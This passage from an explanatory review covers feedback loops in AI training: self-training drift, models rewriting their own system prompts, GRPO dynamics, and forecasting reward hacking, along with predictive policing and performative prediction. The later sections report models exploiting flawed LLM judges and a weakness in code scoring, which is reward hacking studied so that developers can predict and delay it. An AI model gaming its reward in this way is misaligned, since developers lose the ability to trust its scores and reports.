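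Ko and Geiping also mention a case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which more than 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with hardly any words. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. If so, the loop gain on that tone was above 1, but the outcome was still highly predictable. A high gain makes outcomes unpredictable only when the thing it amplifies varies from run to run, and here the initial bias would have pointed the same way in nearly every conversation.

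Test scores can also be stable across seeds. In Sick, Hoyer and colleagues' *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a model receives only the names of topics, writes its own questions and answers, and trains on them for several rounds. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of its test scores was at most 1.2 percentage points, so the best and worst runs differed by no more than three points. Most of the gains from training were larger than that. The runs could still have learned different things despite their similar scores.

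Runs may vary more when a skill is only just within reach. The 200 small networks that Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained to add long numbers fell into a low and a high cluster, depending on the seed. Those networks did not learn from their own answers, but self-training could widen such a split. Suppose a network answers a kind of sum correctly with probability a and otherwise always makes the same mistake, and suppose it trains only on answers that it has given three times in a row. The share of correct answers in its training data is then

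a³ / (a³ + (1 − a)³)

This is the urn formula from the first section with a power of 3. A network that starts at 60 per cent correct gets training data that are 77 per cent correct. If it learns to match them, the next round's data are 97 per cent correct. For a network that starts at 40 per cent, the data are 23 per cent correct in the first round and 3 per cent in the second. Two seeds that start on either side of 50 per cent would therefore end up at opposite extremes.

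### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A model can also change itself without any training, by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every conversation. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to do this. Each run started from an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted it or declared that no further change would help. Runs were normally limited to 20 versions.

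Stroganov ran each model three times under each of three instructions, for a total of 54 runs. Under one instruction the model had no set goal, under another its goal was to make itself happier, and under the third its goal was to produce a better version of itself. In the runs with the third instruction, Stroganov also checked whether the changes were improvements. The model answered one of its own test questions under the old and the new prompt, then judged the two answers without knowing which was which. Stroganov counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

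| Model | Runs that stopped, of 9 | Drafts rejected | Test conversations per version | New version better / worse / no clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 72% | 14.1 | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68% | 18.4 | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18% | 5.0 | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 16% | 2.7 | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 44% | 5.3 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4% | 2.8 | 0 / 0 / 20 |

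Whether a run stopped depended mostly on the model. The two Claude models always stopped, usually within a few versions, while GPT-4o stopped in 11 per cent of its runs. One GPT-4o run that Stroganov let continue had still not stopped at version 101. The prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words for most of that run, and about 30 per cent of its distinct words were new in each version. Stroganov sampled 20 of the changes, from the first to one near the end, and none made a difference that the model itself could reliably detect. This resembles drift, in which the wording keeps changing without moving the behaviour in any particular direction.

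The other models did not settle either, each in a different way. Grok-4 kept adding single items to a list of values. GPT-5.1's prompts grew longer, though when it rated one answer above the other, the better-rated answer usually came from the older, shorter prompt. In one of its happiness runs, Gemini-3 Pro moved among named characters such as the Weaver, the Gardener and the Prism. It introduced each one by criticising the last, and returned to the same few every four or five versions. A forecaster could expect that cycle to continue but would not know which character the run would end on.

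Three runs per condition support only rough conclusions, which is why Stroganov calls the study exploratory. If a model stops in all three runs, its true chance of stopping could still be as low as 37 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. When the three instructions are pooled, nine stops in nine runs imply a chance of at least 72 per cent for a Claude model at the same confidence level, while one stop in nine implies at most 43 per cent for GPT-4o, so the difference between them is probably real. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and their providers' hidden default settings may affect when they stop.

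The instruction also affected whether runs stopped. Across all the models, 15 of 18 runs stopped when there was no goal, compared with 7 of 18 when the task was to become better. Grok-4 stopped in none of its three improvement runs and in all six runs under the other two instructions.

A model that stops in every run can still stop at very different points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped in all three of its happiness runs, but the final prompts ranged from 8 to 203 words. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after 2, 3 and 10 versions under the same instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in value words between final prompts averaged 0.59 for runs of the same model and 0.48 for runs of different models, so knowing which model wrote a prompt helps only modestly in predicting its content. Stroganov did not test the final prompts against any outside standard.

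### What damps the loop

Fresh human text is the most direct remedy for drift. Suppose human writers use "sofa" half the time, and each of the 100 texts that train the next model has a 10 per cent chance of coming from a human. Any departure from one half then shrinks by an average of 10 per cent each generation, which is a loop gain of 0.9. Sampling errors still occur, but they no longer build up without limit. The share of "sofa" varies around one half with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the chain keeps about 95 per cent of its variety indefinitely. With only 1 per cent human text, or an average of one text per generation, the standard deviation is 29 points and the chain still keeps about two thirds of its variety.

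Keeping old data is even more effective. Suppose the first model learns from 100 human texts, each generation adds 100 of its own, and each new model learns from the whole collection. The process resembles Pólya's urn, and the chain loses less than 1 per cent of its variety, however long it runs. The human share of the collection falls towards zero, so most of the protection comes from old samples that dilute each new error. This fits earlier work cited by Liu and Han, which found that errors stay bounded when real data remain in the training set.

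The amount of dilution needed to preserve variety depends on the model. Liu and Han also ran chains in which only 30% of the texts used the replayed seed. After three generations, variety among those texts was still 0.93 for the 1.6-billion-weight model (compared with 0.15 when all the texts used the seed) but had fallen to 0.37 for the 3-billion-weight model. Two generations later, the larger model's other texts were also losing variety, because the favoured phrases had become common in the shared training data.

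A filter can also damp a loop, but only if it checks for the right thing. Guo and colleagues compared chains with no filter, chains that kept a random 70 per cent of the passages, and chains that kept the best 70 per cent according to a larger model. That model scored whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether the passage contradicted itself and whether a summary preserved its meaning. By the tenth generation, the score for consistent grammar was 0.31 with no filter, 0.33 with the random filter and 0.48 with the quality filter. An evaluator from a different model family gave almost the same result, so it is less likely that the filter just favoured text like the evaluator's own.

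Liu and Han's chains also had a quality filter, which did not help. It rejected texts that were too short or repeated themselves, but it checked each text separately, so a phrase that appeared once in every text always passed. To catch this kind of collapse, a filter has to compare texts with one another.

Sick and colleagues have the model check its own output. The model must give the same answer when it sees its question afresh and when it sees a paraphrase. The method then discards questions that the model already answers correctly every time. On a broad knowledge test, a small model's score rose from 37.5 to 42.7 per cent without these filters and to 47.7 per cent with both. But agreement shows only that an answer is consistent, and Sick and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes the model makes every time still enter the training data.

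The method limits the damage in two other ways. First, it shows the generated answer as a hint to a second copy of the model, the teacher, and trains the model to match the teacher's word probabilities rather than copy the answer. With both filters off and three quarters of the answers replaced by wrong ones, the model still gained 3.3 points, while one trained to copy the answers ended 4.4 points below its starting score. Second, the teacher's weights are a running average of the model's weights over about 20 training steps, so one bad batch cannot immediately distort the next batch's targets. Without the averaging, the score reached only 38.1 per cent.

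For a model that edits its own prompt or code, the main safeguard is the rule for accepting a change. Suppose each version answers about half of 100 new test questions correctly. The standard deviation is then 5 points for each score and about 7 for the difference between two scores. If the rule accepts any version that scores higher than the last, a change that does nothing passes about half the time, and one that lowers the expected score by 2 points passes 39 per cent of the time. Over many rounds, the loop accumulates useless and harmful changes that happened to score higher.

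Requiring the new version to win by two standard deviations, or 14 points, cuts these chances to about 2 per cent and 1 per cent. But a real improvement of 5 points then passes only one time in ten. With 2,500 questions, the same rule requires a margin of less than 3 points, and the 5-point improvement passes 94 per cent of the time. A strict rule therefore slows the loop unless the tests are large enough to detect the gains that developers expect.

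None of the models in Stroganov's study used such a margin. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes and explanations from the improvement runs and found none that treated the model's own test results as subject to chance. No model repeated a test to see whether the result held. Stroganov later checked the changes with a rule that accepts a verdict only if it stays the same when the two answers are swapped. This rule would have rejected all 20 GPT-4o changes in the sample.

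A well-damped loop may also stop improving. Sick and colleagues' small model gained 5.6 points in its first three rounds and another 4.6 in the next four. After twelve rounds it had slipped to 46.2 per cent, and it was still at that level after twenty. The gain per round fell to zero, whereas it should have risen if better models had written better questions and so produced larger gains. Sick and colleagues conclude that the method can only amplify knowledge the model already has.

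## Whether one can tell beforehand which behaviour reward will amplify

A self-training loop amplifies whatever a model already tends to write. Reinforcement learning adds a score, and training then favours the behaviours that score well. This should make the outcome easier to predict, because a forecaster can study the scoring rule before the run starts. But a behaviour earns reward only if the model tries it, so the forecaster also has to know which behaviours the model is likely to try, and these keep changing during training.

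### How reward changes what the model tries

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. The model writes a group of answers, often eight or sixteen, to the same problem, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The model writes its next group with the new probabilities, so each update affects the answers used in the next one.

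If only one of eight answers is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of 2.65. If seven are right, each of them gets only 0.38. *Beyond Variance* (2026) calls this rare-event amplification. A success counts most on problems that the model usually fails, and a failure counts most on problems that it usually solves. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

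Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) explain in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that GRPO compares answers within a group and strengthens features that are more common among the correct answers than among the incorrect ones. A habit that has no bearing on correctness is therefore not strengthened on average, though it can still become more common by chance when few answers are right.

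The reward does not distinguish between two correct methods, so it leaves open how often the model should use each. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show that sampling settles the question instead. The more common method turns up more often in each group and so gets a larger total push. If the model uses the two methods with probabilities p₁ and p₂, one training step changes the logarithm of their ratio by an average of

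η × A × K × (p₁ − p₂)

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of a correct answer and K is the number of answers in a group. With probabilities of 30 and 20 per cent, the gap in the formula is 0.1. Once they have moved to 40 and 10 per cent, the gap is 0.3 and the logarithm grows three times as fast. A method whose share has fallen to 1 per cent is missing from 92 per cent of groups of eight, so it rarely gets a chance to recover.

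Lochab and colleagues tested this in a toy problem with a short list of possible outputs, three of them correct. When all outputs started out equally likely, one correct output came to dominate, and chance in the early samples determined which one. The process resembles a Pólya urn, except that the leading output's share grows on average instead of staying constant.

The overall success rate is easier to forecast than the behaviour that produces it. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses GRPO with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Over repeated rounds, the chance of success converges to a fixed value that is always higher than the reference model's. The proof does not cover which of several successful behaviours produces the improvement.

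### Betting on the most successful style

An obvious forecast is that reward will most amplify the behaviour with the highest success rate. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives this some support. Models trained with RL used the more successful reasoning patterns more often than models without RL training, while the success rate of each pattern sometimes hardly changed. Much of the improvement therefore came from choosing better among patterns the model already had.

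In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) found exceptions. They trained language models from scratch, so they knew exactly what text each model had been trained on. The pre-training text included several collections of worked mathematics problems, each in a distinct format, so the format of an answer showed which collection the model was imitating.

Before RL, a model with 150 million parameters wrote 62 per cent of its answers in the style of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28 per cent in the style of another dataset, TinyGSM. Both styles solve problems by writing short programs. During RL on school mathematics, the model switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM style within its first pass through the training problems, although the other style had been more than twice as common at the start.

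Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pre-training data. The new model started RL with similar proportions of the two styles, and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but RL amplified the OpenMathInstruct1 style. Overall accuracy dropped as the model switched and ended below the first model's. RL had amplified the less common style in the first model, so a forecaster who always chose the more common style, or always the more accurate one, would have been wrong about one of the two models.

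Multiplying a style's share by its accuracy might predict the outcome better, since the product is the rate at which the style earns rewards. With shares of 28 and 62 per cent, the rarer style earns more only if it is over 2.2 times as accurate. The extra pre-training data may have narrowed the accuracy gap enough to change which style earns more.

Yet the product also gives the wrong prediction in one of the experiments. A larger model, with a billion weights, ended up solving problems in ordinary language, even though this was its least common style at the start and its TinyGSM answers were more accurate. The product would therefore have favoured TinyGSM. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at reaching correct answers in ordinary language. If so, the style's accuracy had more room to rise during training, which could not be seen from a measurement made beforehand.

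Developers can also change how completely one style of answer takes over. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the 150-million-weight model still gave most of its answers in the TinyGSM style but kept some in ordinary language. The accuracy of its single answers was about the same.

### Different strategies for different problems

One style of reasoning need not take over on every kind of problem. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, gave a model with 1.5 billion weights two kinds of arithmetic puzzle. In one, the model applies a series of steps to a known number, and in the other, it sees the result and must find the starting number. They first trained the model on worked examples that ran either forwards from the start or backwards from the result, with the direction chosen at random for each puzzle.

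Forward reasoning suits one kind of puzzle and backward reasoning suits the other. A model that had learned only forward reasoning solved nearly all puzzles of the first kind and 60 to 65 per cent of the second. A model that had learned only backward reasoning solved 55 to 60 per cent of the first kind and nearly all of the second. A model that had to use the same mix of directions on every puzzle would do best by always reasoning forwards, and would solve about 81 per cent.

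*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses RL under that restriction, where a single mix of strategies is used for all problems. It proves that once strategies have specialised, any update that raises average success must lower success on some problem. The model in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment avoided this trade-off by learning which direction to use on each puzzle. After RL on longer puzzles, it solved at least 95 per cent of each kind in all three runs. The forward-only models levelled off at about 60 per cent and the backward-only models at about 50.

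When Krishnamurthy and colleagues made 75 or 90 per cent of the RL puzzles the kind suited to forward reasoning, the share of forward reasoning rose to match. The model was choosing the better method for each puzzle, so a forecaster who knew the mix of puzzles could have predicted the share. Someone who only counted styles would have wrongly concluded that RL was amplifying forward reasoning regardless of the puzzle. In the *Echo Chamber* experiments, there was no kind of problem on which only one style worked well, which may be why one style could take over completely.

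### Actions that are rare at the start

All these strategies were common enough for the model to try them from the beginning. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured what happens when the rewarded action is rare. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text puzzles in which, for example, a key opens a locked chest four times in five. In 5 per cent of cases, the lock has changed and only the other tool in the room, perhaps a hammer, will work. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work than the key.

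They varied how often the training games showed this switch, then ran RL with a reward for getting out of the room. Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine pairings of obstacle and tool, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 learned it for some. This division is as sharp as the one in small networks learning addition, where different seeds produced two clusters of scores. Where the switch was rarest in the training games, RL made it even rarer because the key kept earning rewards.

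A single number, computed before training, predicted which runs would succeed. It is the number of groups in which the model can be expected to switch and win at least once. If one attempt at a problem does so with probability q, a group of N attempts contains at least one such success with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups, D. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted a curve to 400 runs:

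chance of learning the switch = 1 − exp(−exp(3.47 log₁₀ D − 5.75))

The chance is about one in ten with 10 successful groups, even with about 35, and nine in ten with about 80.

The formula explains why large groups did badly when the total number of attempts was fixed. A standard run makes 102,400 attempts, or 25,600 groups of four, and about 1,280 of those groups involve a changed lock. If the model switches and wins in 2 per cent of its attempts at changed locks, about 99 groups will contain a success, which gives a 96 per cent chance of learning the switch. The same attempts make only 400 groups of 256, about 20 of them with a changed lock. Even if all 20 contain a success, the chance of learning the switch is only 25 per cent. In the experiment, nine of ten runs learned the switch with groups of four, and one of ten did with groups of 256.

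An action that seems impossible to learn may only need a longer run. No run learned one especially rare switch with the standard number of attempts, but 15 of 20 learned it with four or eight times as many, close to the formula's prediction of 15.1. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues divided a run's attempts among eight fresh starts, only three of ten seeds learned the switch in any of them, compared with nine of ten when the run continued uninterrupted.

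The threshold of 35 groups depends on the recipe, and a lower learning rate, for example, raised it by a factor of two to three. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried twelve changes to the recipe and fitted one curve to all the results. When they left out one recipe and predicted it from the rest, the prediction worked if the recipe fell between others they had tested but failed if it fell outside that range, as with lower learning rates and new model sizes. A developer who moves to a larger model would therefore have to measure the threshold again. Near the threshold, the forecast is only a probability, and two runs of the same recipe can end on opposite sides of it.

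A forecaster also has to measure how often the model completes the whole task, because skill at the separate steps is not enough. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) studied three small language models on tasks that combine several simple operations. Some versions could carry out every operation reliably but still failed to improve under RL, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. After enough training on complete solutions for the model to succeed occasionally, RL led to large gains.

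### Which flaw a model exploits first

The same reasoning applies to unwanted behaviours. When no simple rule can check an answer, developers often use a second language model to judge it, and some of these judges accept answers that contain no solution. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict before training which of 14 known types of flawed answer a model would exploit first.

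Their forecast multiplies how often the starting model produces a type of flawed answer by how often the judge accepts it. Each training step uses 256 answers. If the model gives one type 2 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 60 per cent of those, the type receives about 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1 rewards per step. A second type that the model gives 1 per cent of the time, with 90 per cent acceptance, receives about 2.3. They therefore predict that the model will exploit the first type first, although the judge accepts a larger share of the second.

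Without intervention, only 19 of the model's roughly 175,000 responses belonged to any of the 14 types of flawed answer, far too few for exploitation to begin. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, mixed with flawed ones in three proportions. They rotated the proportions among the types so that each type was common in some runs and rare in others. They then did 36 main runs of 300 steps with seven judges.

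The model came to exploit a flaw in 12 of those runs. In all 12, the type that came first had the highest product of the model's production rate and the judge's acceptance rate. Ranking the types by acceptance rate alone would have identified it in 6 runs, and ranking them by production rate alone in 2. In 5 runs, it ranked first on neither rate.

Lyu and colleagues also recorded forecasts before ten further runs. In six, they mixed in only two types, chosen so that the product and one of the two rates predicted different winners. The product correctly predicted the first winner in all six. In the other four, they blocked one type by rule, and the product correctly predicted three of the four winners, while the acceptance rate alone predicted none.

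The product also roughly predicts when exploitation will begin. In the main runs, it began at a step equal to about 280 divided by the number of rewards per step. The fitted formula gives step 89 for a type that earns 3.1 rewards per step and step 119 for one that earns 2.3. The margin of error is wide, from about half the predicted step to nearly twice it. In the nine further runs where the product had predicted the right type, exploitation always began within that margin.

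A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. One judge graded 98 per cent of ordinary answers correctly, and another graded 93 per cent correctly. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the less accurate judge in only one, because the more accurate judge accepted the relevant flawed answers more often.

Exploitation also began only on hard problems, which the model had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. Judges that could be fooled rewarded about 20 per cent of answers to hard problems and more than 60 per cent of answers to easy ones. Group normalisation gives a rewarded answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are rewarded, so a flawed answer that the judge accepted got about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

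The product did very well here, but it would have failed for the larger model in the *Echo Chamber* experiments. One likely reason is that a fixed judge goes on accepting a given flawed answer at about the same rate throughout training, whereas a model can become much better at a style of reasoning. The product also ranks only the types on the forecaster's list, and a larger model may find a flaw that nobody has listed. Lyu and colleagues used one small model, raised its production rates artificially and looked for flaws that other researchers had already described.

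### When exploitation takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, forecast the onset of reward hacking in programming tasks with a known weakness in the scoring. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers exploit the weakness. The starting rate of hacking did not determine the onset, and some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach it.

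For each programming problem, their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It does not represent the model's weights. At each simulated step, it draws a group of outcomes for some of the problems, then updates the probabilities for all of them using effects learned from real runs, such as how much a rewarded hack on one problem increases hacking on others. Because the draws are random, repeated simulations give a range of onset times.

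Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights and used it to forecast eight recipes for a model with 4 billion. They had also carried out each of those recipes ten times for real. As a comparison, they repeatedly used five of the ten real runs to predict the median onset of the other five. The table gives the average error in the predicted median:

| Recipe for the larger model | Simulator | Five real runs |
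|---|---|---|
| Random order of problems, as in the small runs | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Another random order | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Problems most prone to hacking first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Problems most prone to hacking last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 answers per problem instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 answers per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
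| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The zeros in the last recipe probably come from how Deng and colleagues record runs that never reach the onset, not from accurate forecasting. They record the final step of such a run, so two sets of runs that never reach the onset agree perfectly. Without that recipe, the averages are 12.9 and 26.9 per cent.

Surprisingly, a simulation fitted to a smaller model predicted the onset better than five real runs of the same recipe. The onset varies so much from run to run that the median of five runs depends heavily on chance. The simulator had less relevant data, but it could run each recipe a hundred times. Its lead was much smaller for early onsets. On a score for predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have reached the onset, where lower is better, the simulator averaged 0.079 and the five real runs averaged 0.083.

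Larger groups, meaning more answers per problem, made hacking start earlier in these experiments but made the rare switch harder to learn in the chest puzzles. The two results are compatible because the experiments held different quantities fixed. Deng and colleagues kept the number of problems per step the same, so larger groups meant more answers in total and more chances to find the weakness. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues kept the total number of attempts the same, so larger groups meant fewer problems.

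Developers can also use such a forecast to change the outcome. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four new orders for the training problems. In real runs, hacking began on average 97 per cent later with these than with four standard orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before it began. The ten small runs took about 133 hours on one graphics processor, less than three runs of the larger model would take, so the method soon saves computing time when developers have many recipes to compare.

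The simulator needs reference runs on the same set of problems, with the same weakness, in which hacking has already appeared, so it cannot predict when a kind of hacking that only the larger model can discover will start. Deng and colleagues also note that individual simulated runs do not always match real ones closely, even when the simulator forecasts the typical onset well.

### After the first winner

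Forecasts of which behaviour reward will amplify first, and of the range of times when this may begin, are more reliable than forecasts of the path that follows or of the finished model. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a second type of flawed answer sometimes replaced the first, which the product did not predict. An answer gains from training only if it earns more reward than the average of its group. If the judge at first accepts 20 per cent of all answers, the type with 60 per cent acceptance is 40 points above the average and the type with 90 per cent is 70 points above it. The type with 60 per cent acceptance still grows faster overall, because the model produces it twice as often.

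Once the first type fills most of each group, the average acceptance is close to 60 per cent. That type no longer has an advantage over the average, while the other is still 30 percentage points above it. The second type can then take over if the model still produces it occasionally. In four of the runs with two types, the type that the judge accepted less often became dominant first. The other type replaced it by the end of training in three of these runs, starting 10, 20 and 130 steps later. In the fourth, the model had stopped producing the second type, so the first remained dominant. A forecaster could have identified the likely successor from the acceptance rates, but could not have predicted whether the model would keep producing it long enough for it to take over.

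Training can also produce strategies that hardly exist at the start. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a model to simplify strings of symbols one rule at a time, then gave it problems too long to solve that way within the space allowed. On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. During RL, it first got better at applying single rules. After about 5,000 training steps, it increasingly combined several rules into one valid shortcut, and by about step 12,500 it used such shortcuts more than single rules. Sampling the starting model would have revealed the single rules but not the shortcuts it later came to prefer.

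Late in training, the narrowing itself can harm accuracy. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) saw accuracy collapse after a long period of improvement in two families of models and under five training recipes. They define a strategy as a set of answers that training strengthens or weakens together. They prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and the length of answers, GRPO and two related methods will very probably concentrate on a single strategy for each problem. The proof does not identify that strategy, and it allows the strategy to differ between problems, as in the forward and backward puzzles.

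Huang and colleagues argue that a model needs a minimum number of strategies to keep solving varied problems, and that accuracy collapses when it has too few. They therefore monitor how similarly the answers in a group push the model during training. Their index divides the squared length of the combined push by the sum of the squared lengths of the separate pushes. It is about 1 when the pushes are unrelated and equals the number of answers when they are identical. They set an alarm level of 1.013 using models that had not yet gone through RL. In the GRPO run that they show in detail, the index crossed this level well before accuracy fell. Because the index is calculated from answers that the model writes during training, developers can use it to detect a coming collapse partway through a run, but not to forecast one before the run starts.

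## What happens when learners reshape their data or adapt to one another

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the problems and the scoring rule stayed fixed while the model changed. A deployed model can also change its surroundings. A traffic forecast sends drivers onto other roads, and an assistant's answers end up in the text that its successor learns from. The feedback loop then includes the outside world, or other learners adapting at the same time. Mathematicians have proved that some of these loops are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

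### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols record the crimes they find. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this as a Pólya urn. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and the urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

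An officer's patrols between two areas follow the urn model that learns from reward, with crimes found as the rewards. If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols in each is random, so the officer may end up spending 80 per cent of the time in one of them.

If the rates differ even slightly, one area ends up with all the patrols. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 52.4 per cent of their time in B. An evenly mixed urn receives new balls in that proportion. But once 52.4 per cent of the balls are B's, the officer also visits B more often, so B gets 54.8 per cent of the new balls. The ratio of B to A among new balls is always 1.1 times the ratio already in the urn, so no mixture is stable. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols goes to 100 per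 cent.

With rates this close, the runaway is extremely slow. Cutting A's share tenfold takes about 10¹¹ times as many days, according to the formula for urns that learn from reward. The runaway is faster if the system deletes old records, because new records then keep their influence. Ensign and colleagues simulated two neighbourhoods of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug crime. Each old record had a 1 per cent chance of being deleted each day. One neighbourhood should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn moved towards sending all of them there.

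Crimes that residents report enter the records regardless of where the officer is, which weakens the feedback loop. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the Oakland neighbourhood about 60 per cent of patrols. That is still too many, but the outcome is now a single stable point close to the right one. The calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues consider doubtful.

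Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball has the other colour. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, this keeps 10 per cent of the crimes found in A and 90 per cent of those found in B. New records from each area then accumulate at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times its crime rate, so the mix of new records depends only on the crime rates. However, the correction discards data. If the two crime rates were equal, only 18 per cent of the crimes found in this example would be recorded.

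The correction also worked on PredPol, a commercial system, without any change to its internal workings. Over 300 simulated years, PredPol's allocation varied wildly from run to run with unfiltered records, but fluctuated around the correct share with filtered ones.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose actual watch time averages α × quality + β × prediction. Retraining on these data makes that average the next prediction. Any difference between two starting predictions is multiplied by β each round, so β is the loop gain.

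With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the platform's own display has nine times the weight of quality, yet the predictions converge to quality, and half of any initial difference disappears in about seven rounds. With β = 1.5, differences grow without limit. Developers can prevent this with a penalty δ on large predictions, which lowers the gain from β to β / (1 + δ). With δ = 1, the gain falls to 0.75, and the predictions settle at one fifth of the true quality values but still rank the videos correctly.

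If only the ranking matters, developers can instead rescale all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this leads to the right ranking however strong the positive feedback is, unless the first predictions are exactly the reverse of quality. It may take many rounds, since at β = 10 and α = 0.1 the error shrinks by about 1 per cent per round.

These results assume that every round has unlimited data and that the average outcome responds to predictions in this simple way. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) reports that retraining works when a model shifts only the average of the data. When the model also changes how much the data vary, retraining can settle on a poor solution, and with limited data it may not settle at all.

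Hardt applies the same mathematics to language models. If each new training set contains 10 per cent fresh human text, which gave a loop gain of 0.9 in the "sofa" model, an initial bias falls to a tenth of its size in 22 rounds. If developers instead keep all the old text and add new material in the same proportions, the bias falls only as the number of rounds to the power −0.1, so each tenfold reduction takes ten billion times as many rounds. Keeping old text therefore preserves early accidents, though it also protects a model's variety from drift.

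### Models retrained on their own labels

Hardt's language model reproduces the proportions in its training data exactly. Real models may exaggerate them, and Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study how this exaggeration affects the data over many rounds. They imagine a dataset of photographs of healthcare workers, two thirds tagged "nurse" and the rest "doctor", in which nothing visible distinguishes the two. A model that always picks the likelier tag will label every new photograph "nurse". If it labels as many photographs as the dataset already holds, the share tagged "nurse" rises from 67 to 83 per cent. A model that picks tags at random in the learned proportions keeps the share at 67 per cent. Chains of Bayesian learners differ in the same way, depending on whether each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis or samples one.

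Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model misstates a proportion in its training data. If people label m new examples per round and the model labels k, Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total error never exceeds

δ × (m + k) / m

as long as δ does not grow with the size of the dataset. With four model labels for every human one, the limit is 5δ. Roughly speaking, each round adds an error of δ and passes on 80 per cent of the error before it, and 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on adds up to 5.

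They tested this on image recognition, with half of the pictures showing dogs. After about 90 rounds with 80 per cent model labels, the share of pictures the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Gender labels were much less stable. In photographs of activities that more often showed women, 70 per cent of the labels were female, but the first model already predicted female 90 per cent of the time. That gap puts δ at 20 points and the limit at 100 points, which rules nothing out. After 16 rounds, the model predicted female 97 per cent of the time. For activities that more often showed men, the predictions quickly moved towards male. The amplification was strong but easy to foresee, because each group moved further in the direction it already leaned.

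For text, the result depended on the method used to select words. When a small GPT-2 model sampled them, the average number of quotation marks per output, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the most probable continuation, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the formula's limit. The formula does not apply to this search because the search does not reproduce the proportions in the training text. Training the model until it had nearly memorised its data kept the final number to 0.8, but the text became less coherent.

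In these experiments, people kept supplying correct examples of everything, but an assistant that learns from its users gets data only about the answers it gives. Suppose a few early users happen to dislike the better of two ways of answering a question. If developers retrain the assistant to do whatever has worked best so far, it stops answering that way and gets no new data that could correct the mistake.

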